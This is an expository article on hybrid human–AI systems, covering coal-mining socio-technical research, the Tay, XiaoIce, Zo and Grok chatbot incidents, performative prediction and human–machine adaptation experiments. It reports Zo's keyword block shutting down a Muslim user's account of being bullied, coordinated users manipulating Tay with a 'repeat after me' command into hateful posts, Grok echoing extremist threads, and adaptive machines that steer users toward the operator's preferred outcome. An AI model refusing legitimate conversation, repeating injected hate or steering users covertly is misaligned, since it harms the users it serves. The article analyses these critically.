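# Hybrid human–AI systems: how outcomes nobody designed arise, and who must answer for them and repair them

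## What a hybrid human–AI system is

A hybrid human–AI system consists of people and machines that respond to each other and together determine the result. Examples include a chatbot and the people who talk to it, an autopilot and its crew, and a market in which trading programs and human traders react to each other's prices. Engineers build only the machines to a specification, but the behaviour of the whole system depends on how the machines and people interact. It can therefore produce results that no designer intended, as when hostile users turned Microsoft's chatbot Tay abusive within a day of its launch in 2016.

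The human component of a hybrid system includes everyone whose conduct the result depends on: users, operators, overseers and sometimes bystanders. Researchers were studying how people and machines work together before artificial intelligence existed, and some of the best evidence comes from coal mines.

### Design and self-organisation

In *Hybrid Information Systems*, Daniel Boyd (2022) describes two ways a complex working system can arise. The first is design, in which someone outside the system starts from a purpose, works out a mechanism to serve it, and assembles the parts. The designer therefore knows both the mechanism and the outcome in advance. Computer hardware and ordinary programmed software are made this way. The second is self-organisation, in which order forms as the components interact with each other and often with their surroundings. Boyd's examples are living things and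 brains. He holds that nobody can predict the outcome of self-organisation except in very simple cases. One has to wait for it or run a simulation, which he regards as much the same thing.

It is fairly easy to design a system that does what people want, and to improve it by changing the design. But a designed system cannot maintain itself, so it fails unless people keep repairing it, and its fixed responses make it brittle when requirements change. A self-organising system recovers from disturbances and adapts, but this is a benefit only while the system is moving towards an outcome people want. When it is not, people can nudge it by changing the outside conditions it is sensitive to, but pushing it against its own tendencies takes a great deal of force, and it reverts once the force stops.

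A designed component is one that somebody builds to a specification and can correct by changing that specification. A self-organising component is one whose behaviour forms through its own interactions, so others can influence that behaviour but cannot specify it.

Boyd's main claim is that a system combining both kinds becomes harder to predict and influence, but he asserts this more than he demonstrates it. *Hybrid Information Systems* is a short workshop paper by an independent researcher. It contains no experiment and works through only one case, Tay and its successor. It also includes a theory that the information in computers and brains is a separate, non-physical substance, but the distinction between design and self-organisation does not depend on that theory. Evidence on whether such systems are harder to predict and influence comes from work done about seventy years ago.

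### The same machinery, two results

A "socio-technical system" is a system of people and equipment whose performance depends on how well the two fit together. The term comes from research on British coal mining. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls that the idea arose in 1949 during a field project of the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for research on human relations. Before mechanisation, small groups of miners were responsible for the whole cycle of getting coal. The mechanised "longwall" method put far more men on a much longer coal face, gave each man one task, and left coordination to supervisors.

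Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, described the effects in a 1951 paper. According to episode *34* of the podcast Talking About Organizations, which discusses the paper, the work now stretched over such distances and so many shifts that no team could see the whole task, and low morale, quarrels and mutual blame followed. In one Yorkshire seam, the two men had also seen miners return to self-managing groups while using newer methods, with high output and few accidents. Trist writes that the regional coal board objected to their mentioning this because it feared raising expectations it could not meet. The field's founding paper therefore covers only the conventional longwall.

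*Alternative Work Organizations*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, compares two longwall coal faces at neighbouring pits, in the same seam and with the same cutting technology. On the first, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each with its own task and its own pay. On the second, 41 men formed one group, shared one pay note equally, and rotated among tasks and shifts by a scheme of their own. Absence ran at 20.0 per cent of possible shifts on the first face and 8.2 per cent on the second. The first fell behind schedule in 69 per cent of its daily cycles, the second in 5 per cent. After an allowance for poorer haulage, the first face produced 78 per cent of its estimated potential and the second 95 per cent.

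Much of the gap came from what the researchers call "made work", the extra work that one group created for another. The men who cut the coal were paid by the yard and did not mind leaving some behind for the next group to dig out. The men who shovelled it were paid by the ton and gave little thought to how their roof supports would hinder the men who moved the equipment forward. Activities outside the main cycle took up 32 per cent of working time at the first face, and made work accounted for 25 of those 32 points. At the second face, activities outside the main cycle took up no more than half a per cent.

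The comparison covers only one face of each kind, and Trist and colleagues admit that it can establish the direction of the effect but not its size. The seams differed (26 inches of coal on the better face, 21 on the other), so the comparison rests on estimates of what each could have yielded. Trist's own summary of the Durham research, two decades later, makes the stronger claim that output was 25 per cent higher than on a face "similar in every respect" except its organisation. The Tavistock researchers also wanted the group method to spread. Even if the findings are heavily discounted for these reasons, nobody could have predicted from the cutting machine's specification which result to expect.

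That much supports Boyd, but the mines are also evidence against the gloomier half of his claim. The face where the men organised themselves ran for 65 weeks without losing a cut, against 12 weeks for the other. A manager could not have said who would be doing which job on a given day, but could be fairly confident that the coal would come out. Boyd's scheme allows for this, since he says self-organising systems correct themselves if their inner tendencies point the right way, and the shared pay note ensured that they did. He would add that the miners' arrangement was not self-organisation in his strict sense, because the miners designed it deliberately and for a purpose. A self-organising component therefore does not always make a system less predictable, and a lot depends on what its members have reason to do.

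### Where the system ends

It is fairly obvious who is part of the system at a coal face, but elsewhere the boundary is open to argument. Kroes, Franssen and colleagues (2004), in *Treating socio-technical systems as engineering systems*, propose that the system includes anything that is necessary for its intended function and can also be designed.

Kroes and colleagues sort engineering systems in a table by whether they need human agents and whether they need social institutions to work. The tyre on an aircraft's landing gear needs neither. An airplane needs a pilot but no institutions. Civil aviation needs pilots, controllers and maintenance staff, as well as licensing bodies, insurers and laws. The table has only a question mark for systems that need institutions but no agents. Kroes and colleagues reserve the name "socio-technical" for systems like civil aviation. They have a good argument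 for including the institutions, because it is hard to find any technical relation that makes a runway, a luggage belt and a booking system parts of one system.

The rule also separates people who operate a system from people who use it. A pilot performs a function inside the airplane that engineers could in principle hand to an autopilot. Passengers perform no such function, so it would make no sense to replace them with machines. Users matter in a different way, because an object has a function only in relation to what people want to do with it. For example, we can't tell from a screwdriver's physical properties alone whether it is a screwdriver or a poor chisel. Kroes and colleagues observe that engineers can usually forget this because they assume people will use the product properly.

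A chatbot that learns from its conversations complicates this sorting. Someone who asks it for a recipe looks like a passenger. But if what she types helps shape the chatbot's later behaviour, she also supplies one of its inputs, which is a function inside the system. That makes her something like crew, though nobody hired or trained her. The second half of the rule still excludes her, because she was never open to design. That may be right for someone building a system for a purpose, but it can leave out the people who made the difference when someone is explaining what the system did. This is why the definition of the human component given at the start is wider and counts people by their effect on the result, whether or not a designer could do anything about them.

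Kroes and colleagues also see limits to their rule. It needs a well-defined function, but an airport has many stakeholders who disagree about what it is for, and none of them can impose their view on the rest. People inside the system also keep changing it as they work. "Total design control", as Kroes and colleagues call it, becomes problematic.

### Roles and the people who fill them

Engineers cannot simply treat people as one more part to specify. Maarten Franssen, one of the philosophers behind the aviation example, explains why in the notice for a talk at KIVI, the Dutch engineers' society. Engineers can design a role, in the form of instructions, and train somebody to fill it, but the person is never identical to the role and usually has several roles at once. An air traffic controller is also an employee, and perhaps a union member or a parent. Kroes and colleagues allow that training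 "redesigns" people, though they put the word in quotation marks.

Boyd lists reasons why people depart from their instructions. There may be more than one set of instructions they could follow. Unlike mechanical parts, people also have their own motives and morals, and may disagree with the purpose, or accept the purpose but think the method wrong.

In the mining research, one role design turned into two ways of working, neither of which management had ordered. Trist and colleagues also compared two adjacent faces that both used the shared-pay system, with the same technology, the same agreement with management, equally qualified men and the same roles on paper. One team settled into fixed jobs and workplaces, while the other moved its men around among tasks. The second team consistently got 2 to 3 per cent more of the available coal. When conditions worsened in the last months, absence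 rose in the first team and stayed level in the second. The comparison covers only two teams.

According to the KIVI notice, designers take advantage of the fact that a role does not fully determine what the person in it does when they rely on a human operator as a safety valve for technical failures. This only makes sense if the operator can do things the design did not provide for.

### Emergence without mystery

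An emergent outcome is a result of the interaction between parts that no single part has on its own and that nobody designed a part to produce. The made work at the coal face is an example. It wasted a quarter of the team's time, but no cutter or shoveller caused that alone or intended it. It arose because the groups worked in sequence, each starting from what the previous one had left, under fourteen separate pay arrangements.

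People often use "emergent" in a different sense, to mean that an outcome surprised them. The outcome at the colliery surprised its managers, who had commended the seam as a "very normal and well established" operation and at first did not believe that the team's organisation could be at fault. But anyone who knows the pay rules and the order of the tasks can work out why the extra labour appeared. Surprise depends on the observer and can disappear while the outcome stays the same.

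A far stronger claim is that an outcome cannot be derived from the parts, even by someone who knows everything about them and how they fit together. Boyd sometimes writes as if he meant this. He calls the higher levels of a computer's workings "irreducible" and gives the example of a byte, a string of eight binary digits, which has a decimal value that no single digit has. But anyone with the eight digits and the coding rule can calculate that value, and programmers expect it and rely on it. If a byte's value counts as emergent, then emergence as such is no obstacle to design, and the trouble with hybrid systems must have another source.

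The more likely source is the lack of a good enough account of how the parts respond to one another. *Creating Order in Hybrid Systems* (Weyer and Reineke, 2005) describes robots built from many simple units, each following a rule such as "if a sensor reports an object, stop, turn and carry on". Such a robot gets through a building safely although no unit has a map. We can call this behaviour emergent and still simulate it, because we know the rules. If the system also includes people, the simulation needs a rule for how they behave. Kroes and colleagues find no unified rule for this. Sociologists tend to model people as acting on dispositions that circumstances trigger, while economists tend to model them as choosing whichever option promises the best result. So the outcome may well be derivable in principle, even though nobody is able to derive it.

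An emergent outcome can still be foreseeable, which matters later for questions of blame. A pit manager could have guessed that fourteen groups with fourteen pay notes would get in each other's way, but not which prop would end up in whose path. Weyer and Reineke add that organisation theorists tend to welcome emergence as a source of learning and adaptation, although the same process can just as well produce behaviour that nobody wants.

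### A hard case: the trained network and the trained employee

The distinction between design and self-organisation looks clean until one applies it to the machines that matter most here. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that a training process adjusts over many examples. People choose the structure, the examples and the target. Nobody writes down how the finished network gets from question to answer. Boyd accepts that its output may be reliable while its mechanism stays obscure, and that the only way to correct the output is more training. ("Guaranteed", his word for the reliability that rigorous training can achieve, seems too strong, as training and testing only ever cover the cases that somebody tried.)

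A trained employee is much the same. An expert designs a procedure, a trainer teaches it, and two people may then do the job identically using quite different pathways in the brain. Boyd describes such taught skills as a combination of design and self-organisation, which also describes the network.

It seems better, then, to apply the two labels to aspects of a thing than to whole things. A practical test is how one would change the behaviour. If a chatbot has a list of blocked words, an engineer can edit the list, and to that extent the chatbot is a designed component. If it has come to flatter people, the engineer can train it further and check whether it still does, which is much closer to what a manager does with an employee.

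The likeness between network and employee has limits, and people disagree about where they lie. Boyd holds that the machine has no motives and is amoral, that only people bring morality or immorality into the system, and that it is a mistake to think of machines as people or people as machines. Weyer and Reineke describe a different approach, taken by the sociologists Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer, who distinguish three levels of agency: the ability to cause a change, the ability to act otherwise, and the ability to control one's behaviour and give it meaning. They treat even the third as largely something that observers attribute to people and machines alike. Whichever view is right, a system is hybrid if its people and machines respond to each other.

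An employee also keeps learning at work, whereas a network may stop learning when its training ends, and this difference matters more in practice. Such a network organised itself during training but stays fixed in use, and Boyd puts it in a separate class from systems whose output develops through use. Here, an adaptive machine is one whose behaviour changes with what people do, whether through retraining, stored memory or the material it reads. Its output may change how people behave, and their behaviour then changes its next output, which creates a feedback loop. Co-adaptation is the longer process in which both sides keep adjusting. None of this happened at the coal face, where the cutting machine worked the same way whatever the men did, and only the men adjusted. A description of an adaptive machine or its users written on launch day can be out of date within hours.

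## Microsoft's Tay and Zo: a failure and a failed correction

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on the morning of 23 March 2016 and took it offline sixteen hours later, after it had praised Hitler and denied the Holocaust. Users had told Tay to repeat some of these posts, and Microsoft never explained how the posts came about, so the evidence for the common account that Tay learned hatred from the public is weaker than it seems.

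### From launch to shutdown

Microsoft aimed Tay at Americans aged 18 to 24. In an official description quoted on the blog Ftrain, the company said Tay was for research on "conversational understanding" and promised that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. According to the project's About page, quoted in OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot*, Tay's main source was anonymised public data that the team had "modeled, cleaned and filtered". The team also added material by a staff that included improvisational comedians.

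Tay also kept a profile of each user. CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot* lists nickname, gender, favourite food, ZIP code and relationship status, and adds that Microsoft might keep anonymised conversations for up to a year. A hostile minority would have much more reach if Tay learned from everyone's conversations, because that would change its replies to all users, while a profile like this changes only the replies to one person.

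Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, described the preparations in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). The team had built in "a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups, and stress-tested the chatbot under various conditions. It then chose Twitter to reach a massive number of users, and expected Tay to improve by talking to them. Lee wrote that the team had prepared for many types of abuse, but he also said the stress tests were meant to make talking to Tay "a positive experience", which sounds more like a test for friendly users than for hostile ones.

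The hostile users arrived within hours. Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, studied 1,000 tweets about Tay and collected press accounts of the attack. Members of the message boards 4chan and 8chan swapped screenshots of their conversations with Tay and told each other how to make it repeat racist statements. One user got it to recite a white supremacist slogan. Microsoft had built Tay to comment on pictures, and other users sent it pictures that drew out remarks about Hitler. Tay also abused the game designer Zoe Quinn, already a target of online harassment, and said that the Moon landings were a hoax.

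By the end of April the account had about 93,000 tweets. If most of them date from those sixteen hours, Tay was posting about a hundred times a minute. *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) argues that Microsoft should have monitored Tay closely enough to keep every offensive post from the public. Microsoft would have needed a very large staff to check posts at that rate, or it would have had to make Tay post much more slowly. Miller and colleagues also point out that nobody outside Microsoft knows whether the company acted because it saw the posts or because other people complained.

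According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter on 30 March while testing it. Tay posted about drugs, and the company withdrew it again.

### What Microsoft stated and what others inferred

Microsoft first blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", in a statement quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. A day later Lee wrote that a "coordinated attack" had "exploited a vulnerability", and he took full responsibility for not having foreseen it. He did not describe the vulnerability, an omission Vanian (2016) noticed at the time in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. Miller and colleagues could not tell whether the developers had known about the weakness before the release.

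The obvious candidate for the cause of Tay's failure is its "repeat after me" command. The day after the launch, Walker (2016) reported that anyone who used the command could make Tay say whatever they typed next. Posts produced this way involve no learning, and a programmer could easily remove the command because it is a designed component.

However, not all of Tay's posts were repetitions made on request. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* describes someone asking Tay whether the Holocaust had happened. Tay answered, "It was made up", with a clapping-hands emoji. The question did not contain that answer. eWeek likewise describes Tay as parroting at first and later generating charged conversations of its own.

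A chatbot could arrive at such an answer in several ways, and the answer would look the same in each case. Something like it may have been in the public data from before the launch and been missed in the cleaning. Tay may have stored a denier's message and reused it as a reply to somebody else. Or the software may have adjusted its underlying network in response to the day's conversations, which is probably what most people mean when they say that Tay learned.

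Tay seems quite likely to have reused stored messages, given the technology it was built on. Neff and Nagy write that Microsoft based Tay on XiaoIce, its earlier chatbot for the Chinese market, and that both could store conversations and search them for likely replies. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) explains how XiaoIce does this. The software keeps a large database of remarks paired with replies. When a user writes something, it retrieves up to 400 possible replies, adds others composed by a neural network, and ranks them all. At first the pairs came from social networks, forums and news comments. Microsoft then added XiaoIce's own conversations with its users, which supplied 70 per cent of its replies by 2018.

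If Tay worked like this, one user's message could turn up in another user's conversation the same day without any retraining, and Tay would still count as an adaptive machine. That Tay worked this way is only an inference from a description of a sister system two years later.

Later accounts tend to be more definite than the evidence allows. The *Case Studies Page* of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems, lists Tay as a case of "poisoning", in which attackers corrupt the data a system learns from. The entry cites only Lee's post, in which Lee did not mention training data. Whoever wrote the entry may have had inside knowledge, since Microsoft recommends the catalogue to security analysts.

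The lesson to draw from Tay depends on which explanation is right. Miller and colleagues treat Tay as "learning software", meaning any software that changes its program in response to its interactions. They argue that such software always has this kind of vulnerability, so developers should expect it. That seems right if the conversations changed Tay. If the main weakness was the repeat command, it was an ordinary programming mistake, which a chatbot that learned nothing could also have had. Tay probably retained some of what people told it, since Microsoft advertised that it would, but it is not known how many of the offensive posts depended on this.

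### Why XiaoIce fared better

Lee contrasted Tay with XiaoIce, which he said some 40 million people were using in China. Vanian reports that 15 million people were chatting with it, out of 40 million followers on the social network Weibo. By either count, XiaoIce was a far bigger trial than Tay, and a longer one, since Microsoft had launched it in May 2014.

Neff and Nagy attribute much of the contrast to the setting. In their view, "functionally similar code" behaved well on Chinese networks and badly among American users. Twitter had a known culture of harassment and pranks and was more public than the networks where XiaoIce ran. Someone who got Tay to say something vile had an audience, which must have been a large part of the appeal.

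Others have pointed to censorship. Vanian suggests that the Chinese authorities would have stopped trolls from talking to XiaoIce in this way, so it absorbed mostly inoffensive language. Peter Bright of Ars Technica, quoted in Santa Clara University's *Tay and Xiaoice have much to tell us*, adds that users in China hold back for fear of losing their accounts.

Censorship may well have helped, but the chatbot still crossed the censors' limits. In August 2017 the Chinese company Tencent removed Microsoft's XiaoBing, as XiaoIce is called in Chinese, from its messaging app. *Uh Oh* (Darrow, 2017), citing the Financial Times, reports that the bot had written that its "China dream is to go to America". Tencent also removed another firm's bot, which had answered no when asked whether it loved the Communist party. Hardly anyone in the United States would have found the remark about America offensive,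 so XiaoIce's good reputation depends partly on who is judging.

The software may also have differed more than Neff and Nagy allow. They based their claim that the code was similar on published accounts, and did not set out to examine how Tay worked. Zhou and colleagues describe safeguards in XiaoIce that Tay may or may not have shared. XiaoIce's developers removed inappropriate content from the database and kept only replies that fitted its character, an affectionate and reliable eighteen-year-old girl. They chose this character after collecting the conversations of millions of people and labelling which of them swore, bullied others or made inappropriate requests, so they evidently knew that some people in China might be abusive. XiaoIce had also been running for almost two years when Tay launched, which gave its developers a lot of time to find and fix its faults.

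This comparison is much weaker than the one between the two coal faces, where the researchers knew that the cutting technology was the same. XiaoIce and Tay had different users, networks and language data, and perhaps different software too. Most plausibly, the weakness was in Tay's software, and it was exposed within hours because the users were organised and the platform was public. A repeat command does little harm among people who use it for jokes, and trolls have no effect on a chatbot that neither copies nor remembers what they say.

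### Zo: one correction, two kinds of error

Microsoft released another English-language chatbot, Zo, in December 2016 and took more care with it. eWeek's *Microsoft Gives Social AI Chatbots Another Try With Zo* reports that Zo started on a single messaging app, Kik, and was harder to trick than Tay into making objectionable comments. Microsoft had also programmed Zo to avoid politics and religion.

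Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* shows what this was like for users. Its author talked to Zo on and off for more than a year. When she wrote "I get bullied sometimes", Zo replied with sympathy and asked what had happened. When she wrote that she was sometimes bullied for being Muslim, Zo answered that it had "no interest in chatting about religion", or told her to stop talking politics. Zo dismissed a mention of a bar mitzvah but gave a friendly reply to a mention of church on Sunday. If she kept returning to a blocked topic, Zo left the conversation.

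A keyword block reacts only to a word, so it cannot tell an insult to Muslims from a Muslim's complaint about insults if both contain the blocked word. Microsoft seems to have chosen the words with Tay's attackers in mind, since Quartz found that nearly all the blocked subjects were ones the attackers had used. As a result, the people most likely to trigger the block in ordinary conversation belonged to the groups the attackers had abused.

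The block also let offensive replies through. In July 2017 a BuzzFeed News reporter tried Zo, and Neowin reproduces the wording. Zo deflected the name of the politician Sarah Palin, as Microsoft intended. But when the reporter asked about healthcare, Zo brought up religion and wrote, in only its fourth message, that "the quaran is very violent". It also offered an opinion on Osama bin Laden's capture when given only his name.

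Nobody would put "healthcare" on a list of dangerous words. Microsoft could have checked Zo's replies for forbidden words as well as users' messages, but a simple search for "Quran" would have missed this reply because Zo misspelled the word. Hostile users do not explain the remark, since Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that it had seen no coordinated attempt to corrupt Zo. The remark probably came from the publicly available conversations and some private chats on which the company had based Zo's personality.

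Microsoft had put a designed component, the list of topics, in front of a self-organising one, the conversational habits that the software had picked up from people. The list could hide some of what those habits produced but did not change them. Lengthening it would have cut off more harmless conversations and still missed the remark about the Quran, while shortening it would have let more abuse through. As long as the rule checked only words, Microsoft could trade one kind of error for the other but could not eliminate both.

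Microsoft adjusted the rule shortly after Quartz asked about these exchanges. Zo became somewhat milder about a few terms, and when someone mentioned Jews or Arabs, it first tried changing the subject, though it still eventually left the conversation. The evidence against Zo consists of a few exchanges that journalists chose to publish, and they do not show how often either error occurred. Microsoft called the offensive replies rare and cited more than 100 million conversations. It closed Zo in 2019.

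### Grok in July 2025

Nine years after Tay, a much more capable chatbot produced very similar posts on the same social network, by then renamed X. Burke (2025), in *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal*, reports that Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, suggested Hitler as the best person to deal with anti-white hatred, accused people with Jewish surnames of extreme anti-white activism, and called itself "MechaHitler". The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, complained, and xAI began removing the posts.

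xAI gave a far more specific explanation than Microsoft had given for Tay. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes it at length. Late on 7 July, an update accidentally brought a set of outdated instructions back into use, and it stayed live for 16 hours. (That Tay also lasted sixteen hours is a coincidence.) xAI's engineers ran experiments, including "ablations", in which one removes parts of a system to see which of them cause the trouble. They traced the posts to a few lines of instructions. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, this made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, so that it reinforced hate speech already present in a thread.

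This process differs from the one people usually imagine for Tay. A language model such as Grok computes each reply from a large set of numbers fixed by training and the text it receives, which here meant xAI's instructions and the posts in the thread. A hateful post can influence replies in its own thread, but it doesn't change the numbers, so it doesn't affect the answer when someone asks the same model about the weather in another thread.

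Retraining the model on hateful posts would change its numerical weights, which could affect replies to everybody, even long after X had deleted the posts. It would also be harder to undo. xAI could remove a few lines of instructions and test whether the behaviour stopped. But a company that has trained a model on bad material has to return to an earlier version or train it further, and may never find out which posts caused the problem.

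Reading alone can still create a feedback loop. Grok answers in public, so a hateful reply becomes part of the thread, and Grok may read it when the next person asks it something there. Other users also see the reply and learn what prompts such replies. The loop can continue for as long as the thread does, without any retraining.

xAI's explanation fits some of the posts better than others. Engadget notes that Grok sometimes referred to the Nazis without any prompting, and a thread with no hatred in it gives a chatbot nothing hateful to copy. The instruction about not fearing to offend may account for those cases, but outsiders have only the company's word for what its experiments found. The instructions can't be the whole cause in any case. They did not contain the antisemitic claims, so Grok must have got these either from the posts it was reading or from its training.

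Hostile or extremist text reached the three chatbots by different routes, in Zo's case without any attack, but their makers all wanted them to be engaging. Microsoft built Tay to entertain. Zhou and colleagues measured XiaoIce's success by the average number of turns in a conversation, which reached 23. When BuzzFeed News asked about Zo's remarks on religion and politics, Microsoft objected to them on the grounds that they would not encourage people to keep talking. xAI blamed Grok's posts on instructions that included "keep it engaging". One easy way for a chatbot to be engaging is to talk as its users do, but its behaviour then depends heavily on theirs.

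## How a learning machine and its users change each other

In the feedback loop between a chatbot such as XiaoIce and its users, the software replies, the user responds, the company records the exchange and uses it to update the software, and the updated software sends the next reply. The loop can take less than a day, as it may have with Tay, or months, if it runs from one version of a model to the next.

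If any step is missing, the loop stops. When nobody records the responses, only the people adapt. When the output doesn't change what people do, the machine is learning about behaviour it doesn't affect, and more data will usually make it more accurate. The difficulty starts when a machine learns from behaviour it has altered. The record also captures only part of people's responses. A company can count how often people press a thumbs-up button, but it usually can't tell who took the advice and regretted it.

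### Predictions that change what they predict

Much of the theory of machine learning assumes that the machine does not affect the source of its data. This is reasonable for weather forecasts, which don't change the weather, but not for traffic forecasts, because drivers avoid a road where they expect a jam. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues proposed a general model of predictions that alter what they predict, which they called "performative prediction". Engineers usually deal with changing behaviour by retraining on fresh data. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) examine what retraining leads to when the machine itself caused the change.

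As a simple example, suppose a video service predicts how many minutes people will watch tonight and queues up that much video. If the prediction is θ, people watch 10 + aθ minutes on average, where a is the extra watching that each predicted minute causes. The service retrains every night by using that night's average as the next night's prediction.

If the first prediction is 0 and a = 0.5, people watch 10 minutes, so the next prediction is 10. They then watch 15, and the following predictions are 15, 17.5 and 18.75. Each round of retraining halves the remaining distance to 20, where the predictions settle because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. With a = 1.1, the predictions go 10, 21, 33.1, 46.4 and keep growing until people have no time left in the evening to watch more and the rule no longer holds. If people react against a prediction, as the drivers do, a is negative. With a = −1, the predictions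 alternate between 10 and 0 forever.

In the general model, θ stands for all the machine's settings, and D(θ) for the pattern of behaviour that results when a machine with those settings is in use. Risk(θ′, D(θ)) is the average error that some other settings θ′ would make on that behaviour. Retraining chooses whichever settings do best on the latest data:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ′ that minimises Risk(θ′, D(θₜ))

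A stable point is a θ that this procedure returns unchanged. The machine is then the best one for the data it brings about. In the video example, the stable point is 10/(1 − a). The name is slightly misleading, because retraining doesn't always lead to it. With a = 1.1, the stable point is −100, and the predictions move steadily away from it.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

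ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that people's behaviour can shift for each unit of change in the machine's settings. γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around the best settings, and the theorem requires at least this much curvature everywhere (strong convexity). β limits how fast the slope of the error can change as the data or the settings change. Retraining settles if people react weakly enough to the machine, compared with how clearly the data determine the best settings. In the video example, with the usual squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that a lies between −1 and 1.

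*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the theorem's assumptions fails, although it may still do so. One of those assumptions, strong convexity, requires the model's error to have a simple bowl shape. A neural network's error does not have that shape, so the theorem does not cover the chatbots people use. The theorem is more useful for showing that the strength of people's reaction matters than for testing a system before a company launches it.

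Convergence also doesn't guarantee a good result. At the stable point of 20, the video service predicts perfectly, but people watch twice as much as they would if it predicted nothing and queued nothing. The prediction error doesn't show whether the extra viewing is good for them.

Retraining also takes each batch of data as given and does not search for settings that would change how people behave. A machine that did search for such settings could lower its error by making people easier to predict. A set of laboratory games has tested something close to this.

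### Games between people and adaptive machines

The video example treats people as a fixed rule that turns a prediction into an average response. Real users also learn how the machine reacts to them, so each side keeps adjusting to the other. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, studied this in its simplest form. Each participant moved a cursor from side to side in a web browser and tried to keep a black bar as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the cursor's position, h, and on a number, m, that the machine chose and the participant could not see. The machine had a different formula to minimise, also based on h and m. The researchers chose the two formulas so that they neither agreed nor were directly opposed. The person would have done best with h at 0.1 and m at 0.7, while the machine would have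 done best with both at 0.

The three experiments, each with 20 people, differed only in how the machine learned. In the first, the machine repeatedly adjusted its number to reduce its own penalty, at one of seven speeds. At the slowest setting it stayed at −0.2, and play ended near the Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own move. At the fastest setting the machine copied the cursor immediately. People learned that it would follow them and chose the position that was best for them given that response. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one side leads and the other follows. People therefore did better when the machine adapted faster.

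In the second experiment the machine shifted its rule slightly between trials, measured how far the person moved in reply, and adopted the best rule against that reaction. After ten rounds of this, play had moved towards a point at which each side's picture of how the other reacts is correct. Better information about the person actually left the machine worse off. (The shift was statistically clear in how the two sides reacted to each other, but not in the positions they ended up in.)

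The third machine tried out two slightly different rules for reacting to the cursor, compared its costs, and moved towards the rule with the lower cost. Play shifted to the machine's ideal point. According to the formulas, if the machine copies the cursor exactly, the person's bar is shortest with the cursor at 0.2. If the machine moves only five elevenths as far as the cursor, the bar is shortest with the cursor at 0, where the machine's cost is lowest, so a person who follows the instructions perfectly can still end up there.

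The costs below follow from the two formulas, at the points that the theory predicts.

| How the machine adapted | Where play tended to go | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Nash equilibrium | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Copied the cursor at once | Stackelberg equilibrium, person leading | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Estimated the person's reactions | Each side correct about the other | 0.060 | 0.043 |
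| Adjusted its rule to cut its own cost | The machine's ideal point | 0.096 | 0 |

Chasnov and colleagues say the last result comes at the human's expense, which is true compared with the 0.080 where that experiment began. But the person still does better than against a machine that never moves. A company could run the third kind of machine and truthfully report that its users were better off than with a product that did not adapt, while steering them to the point that suited the company.

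The third machine also had no estimate of what the person was trying to do. It needed only to compare its own cost under two versions of its rule, much as an internet company shows two versions of a page to different users and keeps the one that earns more.

These games are very artificial. Participants spent ten to fourteen minutes on one number, for two dollars, and a bar on the screen showed them exactly what they were supposed to care about. People who use a chatbot often don't know what they want from it, and may change their minds. They can also notice that something is steering them and refuse to go along. In principle the participants could have done this too, by working out how the machine chose its rules, but Chasnov and colleagues saw no sign of it. The experiments do show that, with the people and the task held the same, the choice of learning rule determined which equilibrium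 the pair approached.

Physical assistance offers a more encouraging example. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, ten people performed a tracking task with a controller that estimated what they were trying to do. The estimate levelled off within about 15 seconds when a participant was active and dropped quickly when the participant became passive. Participant and controller reached steady strategies, and the controller adapted when the participant's behaviour changed. A machine can hardly respond to people's aims without some information about those aims, but the same information would also help a machine with other purposes.

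### A small bias on its way round the loop

A machine can lead people into error without following any rule for steering them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced one small error from people to a machine and then to other people.

Fifty participants each saw 100 groups of twelve faces, each group for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but the participants answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on these 5,000 judgements and tested it on new groups of faces. The network classified 65 per cent of the new groups as more sad.

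The network exaggerated the error because the human answers were inconsistent. They were right only 63 per cent of the time, so the faces gave the network little reliable information about which label to expect. When the picture is a poor guide to the answer, a program trained to be right as often as possible will favour the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot tested this by training the network on two artificial sets of labels, each with the same 3-point tilt towards "sad". The network reproduced only the 3-point tilt when the labels were otherwise correct, but classified every group of faces as sad when they were otherwise random. Training on labels with no errors produced a network that was 96 per cent accurate and showed almost no bias, so the bias came from the training labels.

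Next, a new group of 50 people did the task on their own for 150 trials. They too leaned slightly towards "sad" at first, but this wore off with practice, and they gave that answer 49.9 per cent of the time over the 150 trials. They then did 300 more trials in which they answered, saw the network's answer, and could change their own. When the network's answer differed from theirs, they changed their answer about a third of the time. Working with the network also brought back the bias they had lost through practice, and made it larger. Even before they saw the network's answer on a trial, they chose "sad" 56.3 per cent of the time on average, and 61.4 per cent in the last block of trials.

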